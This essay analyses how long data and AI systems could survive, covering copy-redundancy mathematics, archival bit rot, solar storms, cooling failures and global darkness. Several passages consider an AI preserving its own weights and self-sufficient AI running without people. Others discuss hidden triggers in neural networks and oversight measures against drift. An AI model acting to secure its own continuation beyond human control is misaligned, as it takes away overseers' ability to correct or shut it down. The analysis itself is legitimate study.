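Let µ be the probability that one copy fails in a year, and let N(t) be the number of copies in year t. If the copies fail independently and the system replaces each lost one at once, the chance of losing them all in year t is µ^N(t). The probability of surviving every year is then the product:

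P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

As long as there is always at least one copy, this product stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If N is constant, the total grows without limit and P is zero. Suppose instead that N(t) is logₐ t, for some number a between 1 and 1/µ. The yearly risk becomes:

µ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ µ)

Because a is less than 1/µ, the exponent logₐ µ is below −1. The sum of t^b over all years is finite whenever b is below −1, so the total risk is finite. Rounding N(t) to a whole number, or adding a copy or two to cover the first years, doesn't change this. Logarithmic growth in the number of copies is therefore enough for some chance of surviving forever.

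Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the archive adds one copy each time its age reaches another power of ten.

| Years | Copies | Yearly risk of losing all copies | Risk over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 10–99 | 3 | 1 in a million | 0.009% |
| 100–999 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0009% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00009% |

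The risks in the last column shrink tenfold from one period to the next, and over all future periods they add up to 0.1%. The archive therefore has at least a 99.9% chance of lasting forever, and in year one billion it needs only eleven copies.

Logarithmic growth can also be too slow. If the archive waited for its age to grow a hundredfold before adding each copy, every period would add about 1% to the total risk. There would be infinitely many periods, so the archive would eventually be lost.

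Sandberg and Armstrong also give a formula for how fast the system must make copies, but it contains a mistake. If a share µ of the copies fails each year, a share 1 − µ survives, so the survivors must multiply by a factor of:

R = N(t + 1) / ((1 − µ) × N(t))

The paper divides by µ instead of 1 − µ, which treats the chance of loss as the chance of survival. With a 1% yearly risk, its formula would require the number of copies to grow about a hundredfold every year. The corrected growth factor approaches 1.01, or roughly one new copy a year for every hundred. The mistake makes survival look harder than it is but doesn't affect the theorem.

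A falling risk to each copy can substitute for a growing number of copies. If the yearly risk to each copy falls in inverse proportion to time, a single copy will still fail eventually, but two copies have some chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong mention two physical limits on lasting forever: the expansion of the universe will put distant material out of reach, and matter able to store information may be unstable. An archive that needs eleven copies after a billion years is still far from both limits.

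### One cause that reaches every copy

Common-mode failures break these calculations. Suppose some event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy, however many there are. The chance of avoiding it for a million years is:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

The chance of survival is about 0.005% after ten million years and practically zero after a billion. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the shared risk could be at most about one in a hundred billion a year.

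Partial correlation does much less damage. In an example based on Sandberg and Armstrong's, an archive has eight copies, four of which always survive or fail together. Those four count as one, so the archive is as safe as one with five independent copies. Even if an archive had to square the number of copies to make up for correlation, the number would grow only as the square of a logarithm. But Sandberg and Armstrong assume here that the risk of losing every copy tends to zero as the number of copies increases. If some shared risk never falls towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible.

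Whether new copies reduce the shared risk depends on where they are and how they differ from the old ones. Another data centre that uses the same power grid and software adds little protection. A data centre on another continent protects against regional disasters, and one away from the Earth would protect against some global ones.

Sandberg and Armstrong suggest guarding against faults in the system that manages the copies by having several independent managing systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that break. The higher-level system could also have backups, so the arrangement would look like a slowly growing tree. They accept that this can't remove dangers from outside or flaws in the tree's design.

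### Why archivists don't think the problem is solved

People who run digital archives are less confident about preserving data than the mathematics suggests. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) considers how reliable storage must be to have a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte undamaged for a century. He measures reliability by a bit's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. The required half-life is 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

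Real storage falls far short. In a test at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, a program wrote about 97 petabytes to various storage systems over six months. A little over one byte in a billion was permanently wrong, and nothing had reported an error. From this, Rosenthal calculates a half-life of at most about 200 million years, which is over a billion times too short. He also cites a study of 1.5 million drives in NetApp storage systems, which found more than 400,000 cases of silent corruption in 41 months. Systems detected over 30,000 of these only while rebuilding lost data.

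The billion-year calculation uses almost the same error rate as CERN's. At 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per day, a bit has a half-life of about 130 million years. If errors are independent, keeping three copies with a daily vote raises this to about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, which is more than Rosenthal requires. The optimists and Rosenthal therefore roughly agree on how often bits go wrong, but disagree on whether real systems can keep errors independent enough for voting to work.

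Rosenthal has good reasons for doubt. Most of the CERN systems already spread data redundantly over several disks, but errors still got through. Storage errors also tend to cluster in time and place. In every system they examined, several studies found software bugs that could cause data loss, and a bug can damage the same file in every copy. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of data losses over 20 years. An archive could reduce these shared risks by using different kinds of hardware and software, but that costs more than buying many identical systems.

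He also argues that no affordable experiment could show that a system is reliable enough. In a year of watching a thousand petabytes, a tester would expect only a handful of bit flips from a system that just met the requirement. The check for flips would itself have to be almost free of errors, and passing the test would reveal little about rare failures. Manufacturers' figures, such as a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years for one storage product, come from models instead, as does the 99.99% in the billion-year calculation.

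A system can partly address this by testing whether its errors are independent while it runs. In the five-copy petabyte, about 600,000 bits flip every day, but two copies of the same bit should flip on the same day only about once in 150 years. If that happened in the first year, the operators would have good reason to think that the errors were not independent, and they would still have three correct copies of the bit. However, the test wouldn't warn them of a rare event that destroys everything at once.

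*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2006) models hidden faults, such as a damaged file that nobody notices until the other copy has failed. It concludes that the best ways to make storage more reliable are to find hidden faults quickly, automate repairs and make the copies more independent.

Regular checks and repairs can make an archive last much longer. Suppose an archive has two copies of a file, and each suffers hidden damage about once in ten years. Without checks, both copies will be damaged after 15 years on average. If the archive checks them once a year and repairs any damage immediately, the average rises to about 110 years. With monthly checks, it rises to about 1,200. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that events large enough to cause many errors at once tend to be noticeable. That is reasonable for an earthquake, but the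 NetApp study shows that an archive has to look for smaller faults.

Rosenthal regards preservation as fundamentally a question of budgets. An AI protecting itself might have a much easier task than a library. The two-trillion-parameter model in the report by Salpekar and colleagues would fill about four terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1/250 of a petabyte. Many single-bit errors would barely change how it behaved, whereas Rosenthal's requirement allows none. A rich institution could also afford dozens of copies on different kinds of hardware. His evidence is a strong reason not to assume that ordinary backups are enough, but a weaker reason to think that an AI trying to preserve its weights would lose them.

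### Errors that copies can't reveal

Voting works on stored data because the right answer is whatever the system originally stored. When an AI learns and acts in the world, there is often no stored answer to compare its behaviour with. Some writers on AI safety therefore object that error correction can't keep an AI stable in the long run. Their objection is part of a wider argument called substrate-needs convergence.

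They point out that each level of a computer system needs its own definition of an error. Comparing copies reveals a flipped bit, and a checksum reveals a garbled network message, but neither reveals a computer virus, because its bits may all be exactly as its author wrote them. A neural network could behave normally except on a certain input, and in some designs even someone with full access to the network would have no practical way to find that input.

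An AI's effects on its surroundings are even harder to check. Monitoring one component's effects takes other components, which have side effects of their own. Detection also takes time, and in a chaotic system a small effect can grow large before anything corrects it. On this view, making the AI more capable doesn't help, because the number of interactions to monitor grows faster than its ability to monitor them.

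*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could use its stored copies to limit the drift that error correction can't prevent. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset AIs that do routine work to a tested state. AIs that need to learn for longer could work under supervisors that have learned less and so have had less chance to drift. If testers couldn't produce an input that might trigger bad behaviour, the institution could supervise the AI more closely in unprecedented situations, or inspect its internal computations.

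An institution that feared change enough could forbid philosophical and technological progress. It might then fail to develop the technology to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

The objection is too demanding if it requires an AI to track every effect it has. Some bacteria and human institutions have lasted a very long time without doing this. The AI would only have to notice harmful changes while it could still reverse them. But nobody has a theorem like von Neumann's for the AI's judgement. Copies of the same AI with the same evidence will often make the same mistake, and when they do, a vote among a thousand is no better than asking one. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that voting removes drift that is effectively random, and proposes giving the voters slightly different backgrounds so that their mistakes are less alike.

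## What can a solar storm do to computers?

A large solar storm can disturb power grids on several continents on the same day, so keeping copies of software on different continents protects it less against a storm than against a fire or a flood. The harm depends on what reaches the Earth, because the Sun gives off light, fast particles and clouds of magnetised gas, which arrive at different times and damage different things.

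### Light, particles and magnetised gas

A solar flare is a sudden burst of light and X-rays. It reaches the Earth in about eight minutes, and its X-rays disturb the upper atmosphere, which long-distance radio relies on. *What a Solar Superstorm Could Mean for the U.S* (Sobieszćzyk, Davis and Love, 2026) describes a 30-minute blackout of high-frequency radio across Europe, Africa and Asia in November 2025. Air stops the X-rays high in the atmosphere, so they can't harm computers on the ground.

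The same eruption may accelerate protons to a large fraction of the speed of light. Forecasters call this a solar radiation storm. The first protons arrive within minutes of the flare, and others follow for hours or days.

A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of hot gas that carries its own magnetic field. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024) gives a mass of ten billion tonnes and a speed of over 1,000 kilometres a second. When such a cloud hits the Earth's magnetic field, it can cause a geomagnetic storm. The standard example of an extreme storm is the Carrington Event of 1859, when telegraph equipment sparked and caught fire. The cloud that caused it took only 17.6 hours to arrive, according to *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure* (2023).

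| What arrives | Time from the Sun | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Flare (light and X-rays) | 8 minutes | Radio signals |
| Energetic particles | Minutes to hours | Satellites and aircraft electronics |
| Coronal mass ejection | Under a day to several days | Power grids and satellite orbits |

A geomagnetic storm changes the Earth's magnetic field over seconds to minutes, so it needs very long conductors to do harm. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a once-a-century storm would produce up to about 25 volts per kilometre in the United States. That is less than a hundredth of a volt across a circuit board, but up to 1,000 volts along 40 kilometres of power line. Popular accounts often claim that a storm would burn out every chip or erase every disk, and *Space Weather Effects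 on Critical Infrastructure* says that all computer systems would be useless after an extreme storm. It compares the effects to those of high-altitude nuclear explosions, but such an explosion produces a pulse that rises within billionths of a second and can induce damaging voltages even in short wires.

Data on disks is safe too. The solar storm of 1859 probably changed the magnetic field at the ground by a few per cent of its normal strength in most places. Writing to a hard disk takes a field several hundred thousand times as strong as that change.

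### From the magnetic field to a blackout

A coronal mass ejection does most harm when its magnetic field points south, opposite to the Earth's. The two fields then connect, and energy flows into the space around the Earth. It drives large, unsteady electric currents through the upper atmosphere, and these make the magnetic field at the ground vary. By Faraday's law, a changing magnetic field creates an electric field, in this case in the ground. If the electric field E is uniform and runs parallel to a power line of length L, the voltage between the line's ends is:

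V = E × L

A 100-kilometre power line in an electric field of 5 volts per kilometre has 500 volts between its ends. Transformers at both ends connect the line to the ground, which completes a circuit. If the circuit's resistance is 5 ohms, a current of 100 amperes flows. Engineers call this a geomagnetically induced current. The current takes between ten seconds and 15 minutes to complete a cycle, so for a transformer designed for 50 or 60 cycles a second, it is practically steady.

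A transformer uses an alternating magnetic field in an iron core. The steady current adds a constant field, so during half of each cycle the iron reaches the most it can carry, which is called half-cycle saturation. Some of the field then leaks out of the core. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) describes how this heats the windings and nearby metal parts. The transformer also draws far more current than usual, in distorted bursts.

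The extra current pulls down the voltage across the grid. Operators keep the voltage up with equipment such as capacitor banks, but the distorted current can make safety switches disconnect that equipment just when it is needed. The voltage then falls further, more equipment disconnects, and the grid can lose power within minutes. Most of the transformers survive such a collapse, because a disconnected transformer carries no induced current.

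If the grid stays up, its transformers may overheat. Rivers and colleagues model the temperature of a transformer's hottest part as:

T = T_oil + ΔT × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

T_oil is the temperature of the cooling oil, set at 90°C. ΔT is the temperature rise that the induced current would eventually cause if it continued, t is how long it has flowed, and τ measures how slowly the part heats up. If τ is ten minutes, a two-minute surge causes 18% of the full rise, and a half-hour surge causes 95%. A long, moderate current can therefore do more damage than a brief, strong one.

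The induced current doesn't reach a data centre's servers, because an ordinary transformer with separate windings can't pass on a steady current. The servers lose power only if the grid fails and the local batteries and generators then run out.

### What past storms did

On 13 March 1989, a geomagnetic storm blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec. Equipment supporting the grid's voltage disconnected itself, and the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. Around six million people lost power, most of them for about nine hours. Oughton and colleagues put the damage to equipment at only $6.5 million and total repair costs at $13.2 million.

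In October 2003, solar storms caused power cuts in Sweden and damaged transformers in South Africa (Strickland, 2026, *Sun releases the largest solar radiation storm 'in over 20 years'*). High latitudes usually suffer most, but the South African damage shows that storms can also harm power grids at lower latitudes. *Geomagnetically Induced Currents in the Irish Power Network during Geomagnetic Storms* (2016) suggests that some countries may have blamed storm damage to transformers on other causes.

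The storm of May 2024 was the strongest since 2003. Oughton and colleagues estimate that it produced isolated electric field peaks of about 12 volts per kilometre in the United States, roughly half their figure for a once-a-century storm. Grid operators managed the resulting currents. Strickland describes disruption mostly to satellite navigation, which some farmers use to steer their tractors. Another storm, in January 2026, arrived about a day after the solar eruption that caused it. It coincided with the strongest solar radiation storm since 2003, but experts expected no widespread effects on the public.

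Grids cope with storms of this size, but it's harder to say how they would handle a repeat of the 1859 storm. The Irish study cites an estimate that it was about 1.5 times as effective as the 1989 storm at disturbing the Earth's magnetic field, but damage need not grow in proportion, because voltage collapse and overheating both have thresholds. The extrapolation may also start from too low a figure, since scientists may be underestimating how strongly the Earth's field responds to intense storms, according to YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026).

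### How many transformers would an 1859-size storm destroy?

In 2008 the US National Academies published the most pessimistic well-known estimate, by the engineer John Kappenman. He estimated that a severe solar storm would put more than 300 of the largest American transformers at risk and cut power to over 130 million people, with full recovery taking four to ten years. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, judged that the more likely worst case was voltage collapse with few transformers lost, which would cause a blackout lasting hours or days.

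More recent models mostly give lower estimates than Kappenman's. Oughton and colleagues simulated 10,464 American substations and found that a once-a-century storm would cut power to about 4.1 million people, and a once-in-250-years storm to about 5.7 million, or between 1% and 2% of the population. They counted healthy transformers disconnected by safety equipment as failures, so fewer transformers would be destroyed than their failure count suggests. Rivers and colleagues estimated that even a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years.

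Both results are uncertain. Oughton and colleagues call theirs a lower bound because they leave out voltage collapse and failures that spread through the grid, but they also assume that every place experiences its peak field at the same moment, which raises the estimate. The correlation between their simulated currents and measurements from May 2024 ranged from 0.70 at the best site to 0.02 at the worst. Rivers and colleagues never published their paper in a journal. They report that reviewers thought its regional predictions could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that the team couldn't afford to revise it.

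Much of the disagreement is about whether the grid would collapse before heat damages the transformers. An early collapse would protect them, but they would keep heating if operators kept the grid running. It is also uncertain how long the strongest currents would last and how many transformers are old or of a vulnerable design. Grid owners hold much of that information but often can't release it for security reasons.

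Oughton and colleagues estimate that replacing a transformer takes from days to over a year. It takes days if a suitable spare is nearby. In a 2012 exercise, an American team moved three specially designed spares from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. New transformers take much longer because factories build large ones to order. Even without a disaster, buyers in 2025 commonly waited two years or more. If several hundred failed at once, replacing them all could take many years, especially if the factories had lost power too.

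### How a particle flips a bit

Particles from a solar storm can change the data in a chip's memory. When a very fast proton from the Sun hits the upper atmosphere, it breaks up atoms and releases a shower of other particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge and usually pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one strikes the nucleus of a silicon atom, and the fragments leave a trail of loose charge. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips. In space, protons and heavier nuclei can hit the chip directly.

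A fault caused by one such particle is called a single-event effect. Most are soft errors, but some do permanent damage. A particle can open a path for a large current through a chip, which may burn the chip out unless something cuts the power quickly. A particle can also destroy a high-voltage transistor, such as one in a power supply.

Cosmic rays from outside the solar system cause a steady background of bit flips, and a solar radiation storm on 11 November 2025 added more. *Observations of GLE 77 from the Ground, On Aircraft and Balloons* (Baird, Clewer and colleagues, 2026) describes the storm as the strongest event of its kind at ground level in nearly 25 years. The University of Surrey estimates that aircraft memory could have had around 60 flips per gigabyte per hour at the peak. Radiation at cruising altitude was almost ten times its normal level at that point, which implies a normal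 rate of about six flips per gigabyte per hour.

At sea level, neutrons are about 400 times rarer, so the same memory would have about one flip every three days. The error rate in the billion-year storage calculation is equivalent to one flip every eight days, which is reasonably close. In low orbit, unprotected memory might have around 30 flips per gigabyte per hour, though the rate varies a hundredfold or more with the orbit and the type of chip.

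The radiation storm in November 2025 was only about 2% as strong as the largest on record, in February 1956, when a neutron counter at Leeds in England rose to nearly 50 times its normal rate. A far larger event in AD 774 or 775 caused a jump in radioactive carbon in tree rings around the world. Most reconstructions put it at several tens of times the strength of the 1956 storm. The table gives rough peak rates, assuming it was 50 times as strong.

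| Event | Flips per gigabyte per hour at cruising altitude | At sea level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 6 | 0.015 |
| November 2025 | 60 | Slightly above normal |
| February 1956 | 3,000 | 0.75 |
| AD 774–775 | 150,000 | 40 |

The 1956 figure for aircraft agrees with a Surrey study from August 2026, which found that upsets could rise from a few per hour to thousands, according to the Alton Herald. The figures for AD 774 are simple extrapolations. If the particles arrived over several days, the peak would have been lower.

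A data centre would survive even 40 bit flips per gigabyte per hour. A server with a terabyte of memory would have about 40,000 flips an hour, but its error correction repairs any single flip in a 64-bit word. With 125 billion words, the chance that two independent flips land in the same word within an hour is under 1%. In a data centre with 100,000 of these servers, several hundred might stop each hour because of an error they could detect but not correct. Silent data corruption in the processors would also rise, so a careful operator would discard the work done during the storm.

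Permanent damage would be rare. If neutrons normally burn out ten in every billion power transistors each hour, a storm that raised the number of neutrons 2,500-fold would burn out about one in 40,000 each hour.

### The Airbus recall

An aircraft incident shows how hard it is to prove that a particle caused a computer fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark tipped nose-down for four or five seconds without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Fortune (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need a fix.

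JetBlue traced the fault to one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the control surfaces that tilt the aircraft. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French air accident investigators, says the fault probably happened while control was switching between computers. Airbus found that the computer was vulnerable when running a recent version of its software, and the remedy was to return to the previous version.

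They have not established that a particle hit the computer. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an account from the Belgian solar research centre, Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator and ruled out everything except a particle. Nobody has published a record of the flipped bit. SIDC thinks a cosmic ray is a likelier cause than the Sun, because no solar radiation storm was under way that day. The storm of 11 November came 12 days later.

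US and European authorities have been more cautious than Airbus. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), calls the software's design a "possible contributing factor". EASA, the European regulator, applies the same phrase to a malfunction in the computer, and its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) doesn't mention radiation. The US investigation was still open in May 2026.

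In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects, though he says this is a guess, that the A320's new software added a function that the aircraft's other computers did not check. His team on the Airbus A380's landing gear software kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could restore a corrupted one. If he is right about the A320, the number of particles mattered less than whether the software could handle the errors they caused.

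### Satellites and undersea cables

Satellites have no atmosphere to shield them. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*, a summary of a British government-backed report from January 2026, says an extreme storm could take years off the life of solar panels and permanently disable some satellites. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. *Impacts of the Extreme Gannon Geomagnetic Storm of May 2024* (2025) notes that a Starlink communications satellite fell back to Earth early in the storm of October 2024. A data centre on the ground could survive without satellites, though it might need a cable connection and another source of accurate time.

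Most data traffic between continents goes through undersea cables. A geomagnetic storm doesn't affect the light in their glass fibres, but the cables also need amplifiers, called repeaters, every 50 to 150 kilometres. These draw power from a copper conductor thousands of kilometres long. In *Solar Superstorms: Planning for an Internet Apocalypse* (2021), the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued that currents induced in this conductor could destroy many repeaters at once and cut continents off for months. She had no data on how often repeaters fail in storms, so she assumed a range of failure probabilities.

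Later measurements make this look unlikely. In 2022, Jorge Castellanos and colleagues at Google published voltage readings from four ocean cables during periods of high solar activity. The voltage changes grew roughly in proportion to the magnetic disturbance and, when extrapolated to a storm the size of the one in 1859, stayed within what the cables could tolerate. During the 1989 storm, the voltage induced along a transatlantic cable was about 700 volts, or little more than 0.1 volts per kilometre, because seawater conducts well, which keeps the electric field small. A voltage one and a half times as high would be about 1,000 volts, while the power supplies of long cables provide many thousands. The stations on shore still need electricity, so a long blackout could put a cable out of service even if all its repeaters were undamaged.

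### How often do extreme storms happen?

Scientists have measured geomagnetic storms for less than two centuries, so they estimate how often the largest occur from the number of smaller ones. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical curve they choose. In 2017 Pete Riley and Jeffrey Love put the chance of an 1859-size storm in the next decade at about 10% with one curve and 3% with another, with margins of error that together ran from under 1% to almost 19%. In 2019 a Spanish team led by David Moriña put the chance between 0.5% and 1.9%. A 10% chance per decade means about one such storm a century, while 0.5% means about one every two thousand years.

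Events like that of AD 774 are rarer, occurring once every 1,000 to 10,000 years according to SIDC. Researchers have confirmed about half a dozen in the past 14,500 years, but they haven't measured every year's tree rings, so they may find others. A huge radiation storm does not necessarily bring a huge geomagnetic storm. The 1859 event left no clear mark in tree rings, and nobody knows what the AD 774 event would have done to a power grid.

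Astronomers also study similar stars to estimate how often the Sun might produce a very large flare. In 2024 Valeriy Vasilyev and colleagues examined 56,450 stars similar to the Sun and found 2,889 superflares, each with more than ten times the energy of the 1859 flare. They concluded that such a star produces one about every hundred years. A 2021 study led by Soshi Okamoto, which selected its stars more strictly, had estimated that flares of about that energy occur once every 6,000 years or so. If the Sun had a superflare every century and each sent a great burst of particles to the Earth, tree rings should record around 145 bursts in 14,500 years, but they show about six. The Sun may be quieter than the stars in the larger sample, or superflares may seldom produce particles that reach the Earth.

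### Warning, shutdown and restart

Telescopes can detect a coronal mass ejection as it leaves the Sun, which usually gives a day or more of warning. The severity of the storm depends largely on the direction of the ejection's magnetic field, which is much harder to know in advance. Spacecraft measure that direction about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A cloud as fast as the one in 1859 would cover that distance in about ten minutes.

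The fastest particles arrive with almost no warning. Current alerts are also unreliable, with at least ten false alarms for every real event, according to a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*.

With a day's warning, an AI's operators can save the state of every running program, copy it to other sites, fill the fuel tanks and switch off whatever they can spare. Ten minutes may be enough to save a state, and systems that already save regularly need no warning. Grid operators have a harder choice, because switching off the whole grid would protect its transformers but black out millions of people, and the forecast might be wrong. They are more likely to postpone maintenance, start extra generators and reduce the load on vulnerable lines. They can also install devices that block the induced current where a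 transformer connects to the ground.

A collapsed grid stays down after the storm ends until operators restart it in stages. Most power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with a few that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric dams, and use them to power up a line and start the next station. They have to match supply and demand at each step, or the restored section collapses again. In Quebec this took hours, even though the crews were experienced and neighbouring grids were still working.

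As long as people can repair the grid, even the pessimistic forecasts describe a setback for AI. Several regions might lose power for years, which would shut down much of the world's computing. But most of the idle chips and disks would still work, and regions with less damage could build replacement transformers and run copies of the same software.

Without people, the size of the storm would matter much less, because today's AI systems could not restart a grid. Even a voltage collapse like Quebec's, which crews reversed in hours, would be permanent for every data centre that relied on that grid. Self-sufficient AI would need machines that could restart the grid and replace transformers, with enough power of their own to work during a blackout. It could also avoid much of the danger by generating power next to its computers. In a field of 25 volts per kilometre, a one-kilometre cable between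 a reactor and a data centre would pick up only 25 volts.

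## Which environments stop machines, and which stop organisms?

A data centre with its own reactor could keep running through a solar storm, but it would still depend on the air and water around it for cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the chip soon stops if that heat can't escape.

### How a data centre sheds heat

An H100 at full load gives off about 700 watts from a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp. The heat flows into a metal plate, air or liquid carries it away, and equipment outside the building releases it into the atmosphere. The coolant needed follows from a simple equation:

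P = m × c × ΔT

P is the heat in watts, m is the mass of coolant passing each second, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and ΔT is how many degrees it warms. A rack of recent AI servers can give off 100 kilowatts. If the coolant warms by 10°C, the rack needs 2.4 kilograms of water or about eight cubic metres of air every second. That difference is why AI data centres increasingly pump liquid to the chips.

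Many data centres then cool the liquid with a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. To move an amount of heat Q from cold water at temperature T_c to outside air at temperature T_h, both in kelvin, a chiller needs work of at least:

W = Q × (T_h − T_c)/T_c

A chiller that keeps its water at 15°C must use energy equal to at least 3.5% of the heat it removes on a 25°C day, and about 10% on a 45°C day. Real chillers use several times this minimum, but their consumption rises with air temperature in much the same way.

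Cooling by evaporating water takes less electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre that shed all its heat this way would lose about 3,500 tonnes of water a day. S&P Global's *Beneath the surface* names evaporative cooling as the main way existing data centres consume water. The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which cooling systems work harder in the heat and use far more water. One remedy it suggests is a physical barrier between the hot and cold air in the building.

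Evaporation cools well in dry heat but not at all in saturated air. At 40°C and 20% humidity, it can cool water to about 23°C, the wet-bulb temperature. People rely on evaporation when they sweat, and a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person within hours. A chip at 80°C can pass its heat to air at 50°C without any evaporation. Nvidia says its latest servers can use cooling water at 45°C, which a simple radiator and fans can supply in most climates. A data centre designed for heat can therefore withstand hotter weather than a person can.

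### Heatwaves and cooling failures

Many owners built their data centres for milder weather. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time on record. Several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data centre in London, and Google switched off part of it to prevent damage. Both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group, overheated the same day, and doctors had to work from paper. The heat caused a common-mode failure, disabling both the main system and its backup. First Street's *Climate Risk in Global Data Center Markets* uses the British heatwave as a case study in how heat can exceed a building's design limits.

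Seven weeks later, extreme heat shut down Twitter's data centre in Sacramento. The service stayed online because its other data centres took over. Cooling can fail in cold weather too. On a near-freezing night in November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading for about ten hours on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges.

These failures rarely ruin much hardware. Without cooling, an H100 attached to a kilogram of copper would warm by nearly 2°C a second, but chips cut their own power before they reach a damaging temperature. People then repair the cooling and restart the servers. With nobody to do that, a failed pump could shut down a data centre permanently even though nearly every chip in it still worked.

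### Flood, dust, salt and ash

Floodwater short-circuits live equipment and often reaches the power supply first, because builders tend to put fuel tanks and pumps in basements. When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in 2012, one data centre had working generators on an upper floor but no way to pump fuel to them, so staff and customers carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs for days. Small differences in ground height matter a lot, so S&P Global's *Frankfurt data centers* models flood depths on a grid of 30-metre squares.

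Dust clogs filters and fans and insulates parts that need to lose heat. Salt from sea air is worse because it absorbs moisture once the relative humidity passes about 75%, turning into a thin film of brine that conducts electricity and corrodes metal. Volcanic ash combines these problems. It consists of abrasive fragments of rock and glass, often coated with acids and salts. When it gets wet on a power line's insulators, current can jump across them and trip the line.

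A sealed building keeps all of this out. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen, which would suffocate a person within minutes. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, and Microsoft suspected that the lack of oxygen, moisture and people bumping into things had helped.

First Street finds that about 54% of global data centre capacity operates under chronic climate stress, such as extreme heat or scarce water, and that 79% faces acute hazards such as floods. XDI's *2025 Global Data Centre Physical Climate Risk and Adaptation Report* also covers cyclones, forest fires and soil movement, and its *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres* assesses 2,595 planned sites against 11 hazards. According to CarbonCopy, *154 upcoming data centre hubs are in climate-risk hotspots*. EDHEC Climate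 Institute's *Protection, adaptation, evaluation* estimates that, with severe warming and no adaptation, the risk from extreme weather could reach around 54% of the value of a portfolio of data infrastructure. It adds that distant weather can stop a data centre by cutting its power, water or network.

These figures describe exposure and financial risk, so they are little help in predicting whether software will survive. A site at high risk of flooding may lose only a few days of service in thirty years, and a flood in Texas does not affect a copy of the same model in Finland. Climate change could make computing more expensive and less reliable, but the assessments give no reason to expect it to stop every data centre at once.

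### Years without sunlight

A large enough eruption or asteroid impact would darken the sky worldwide. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues estimated that its fine dust stopped photosynthesis for almost two years and cooled the surface by up to 15°C. Plants died, then the animals that ate them. The world now stores enough grain for roughly four months, so a similar darkness would starve most people, though some might live on stored food, seaweed or crops grown under electric light.

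*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a prepared AI civilisation could survive on nuclear power or on enough stored energy to last several years. A dust storm that covered Mars in June 2018 was a small test of this idea. NASA permanently lost contact with Opportunity, a solar-powered rover, but Curiosity, which has a nuclear generator, worked through the storm.

A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 2.6 terawatt-hours in three years. To supply that, diesel generators would burn roughly 550,000 tonnes of fuel, or about two supertankers full, while a nuclear power station would need only six or seven tonnes of enriched uranium. Stored chemical energy could therefore power a small refuge through the darkness, but a large population of machines would need reactors.

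The data centres also need an industry to replace their chips, and the argument is less complete on this point. Energy is probably not the main difficulty, since coal, gas and nuclear plants need no sunlight and already generate around two-thirds of the world's electricity. The main difficulty is that the industry depends on miners, ship crews, power-station operators and chip engineers, who all need food. If the darkness caused them to starve, today's machines would stop soon afterwards, even with plenty of coal left.

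*AGI and Lock-in* discusses self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't have that problem. Its factories would still face ash in the air intakes and broken power lines and ports, and they would need a huge amount of power. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, uses more than 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about the output of three large reactors, not counting its suppliers. But a machine population could probably survive a three-year halt in chip production. If chips wear out after six years on average, most new ones would still work after three years but very few after ten, so a ten-year halt might wipe out the population unless it had a large store of spares.

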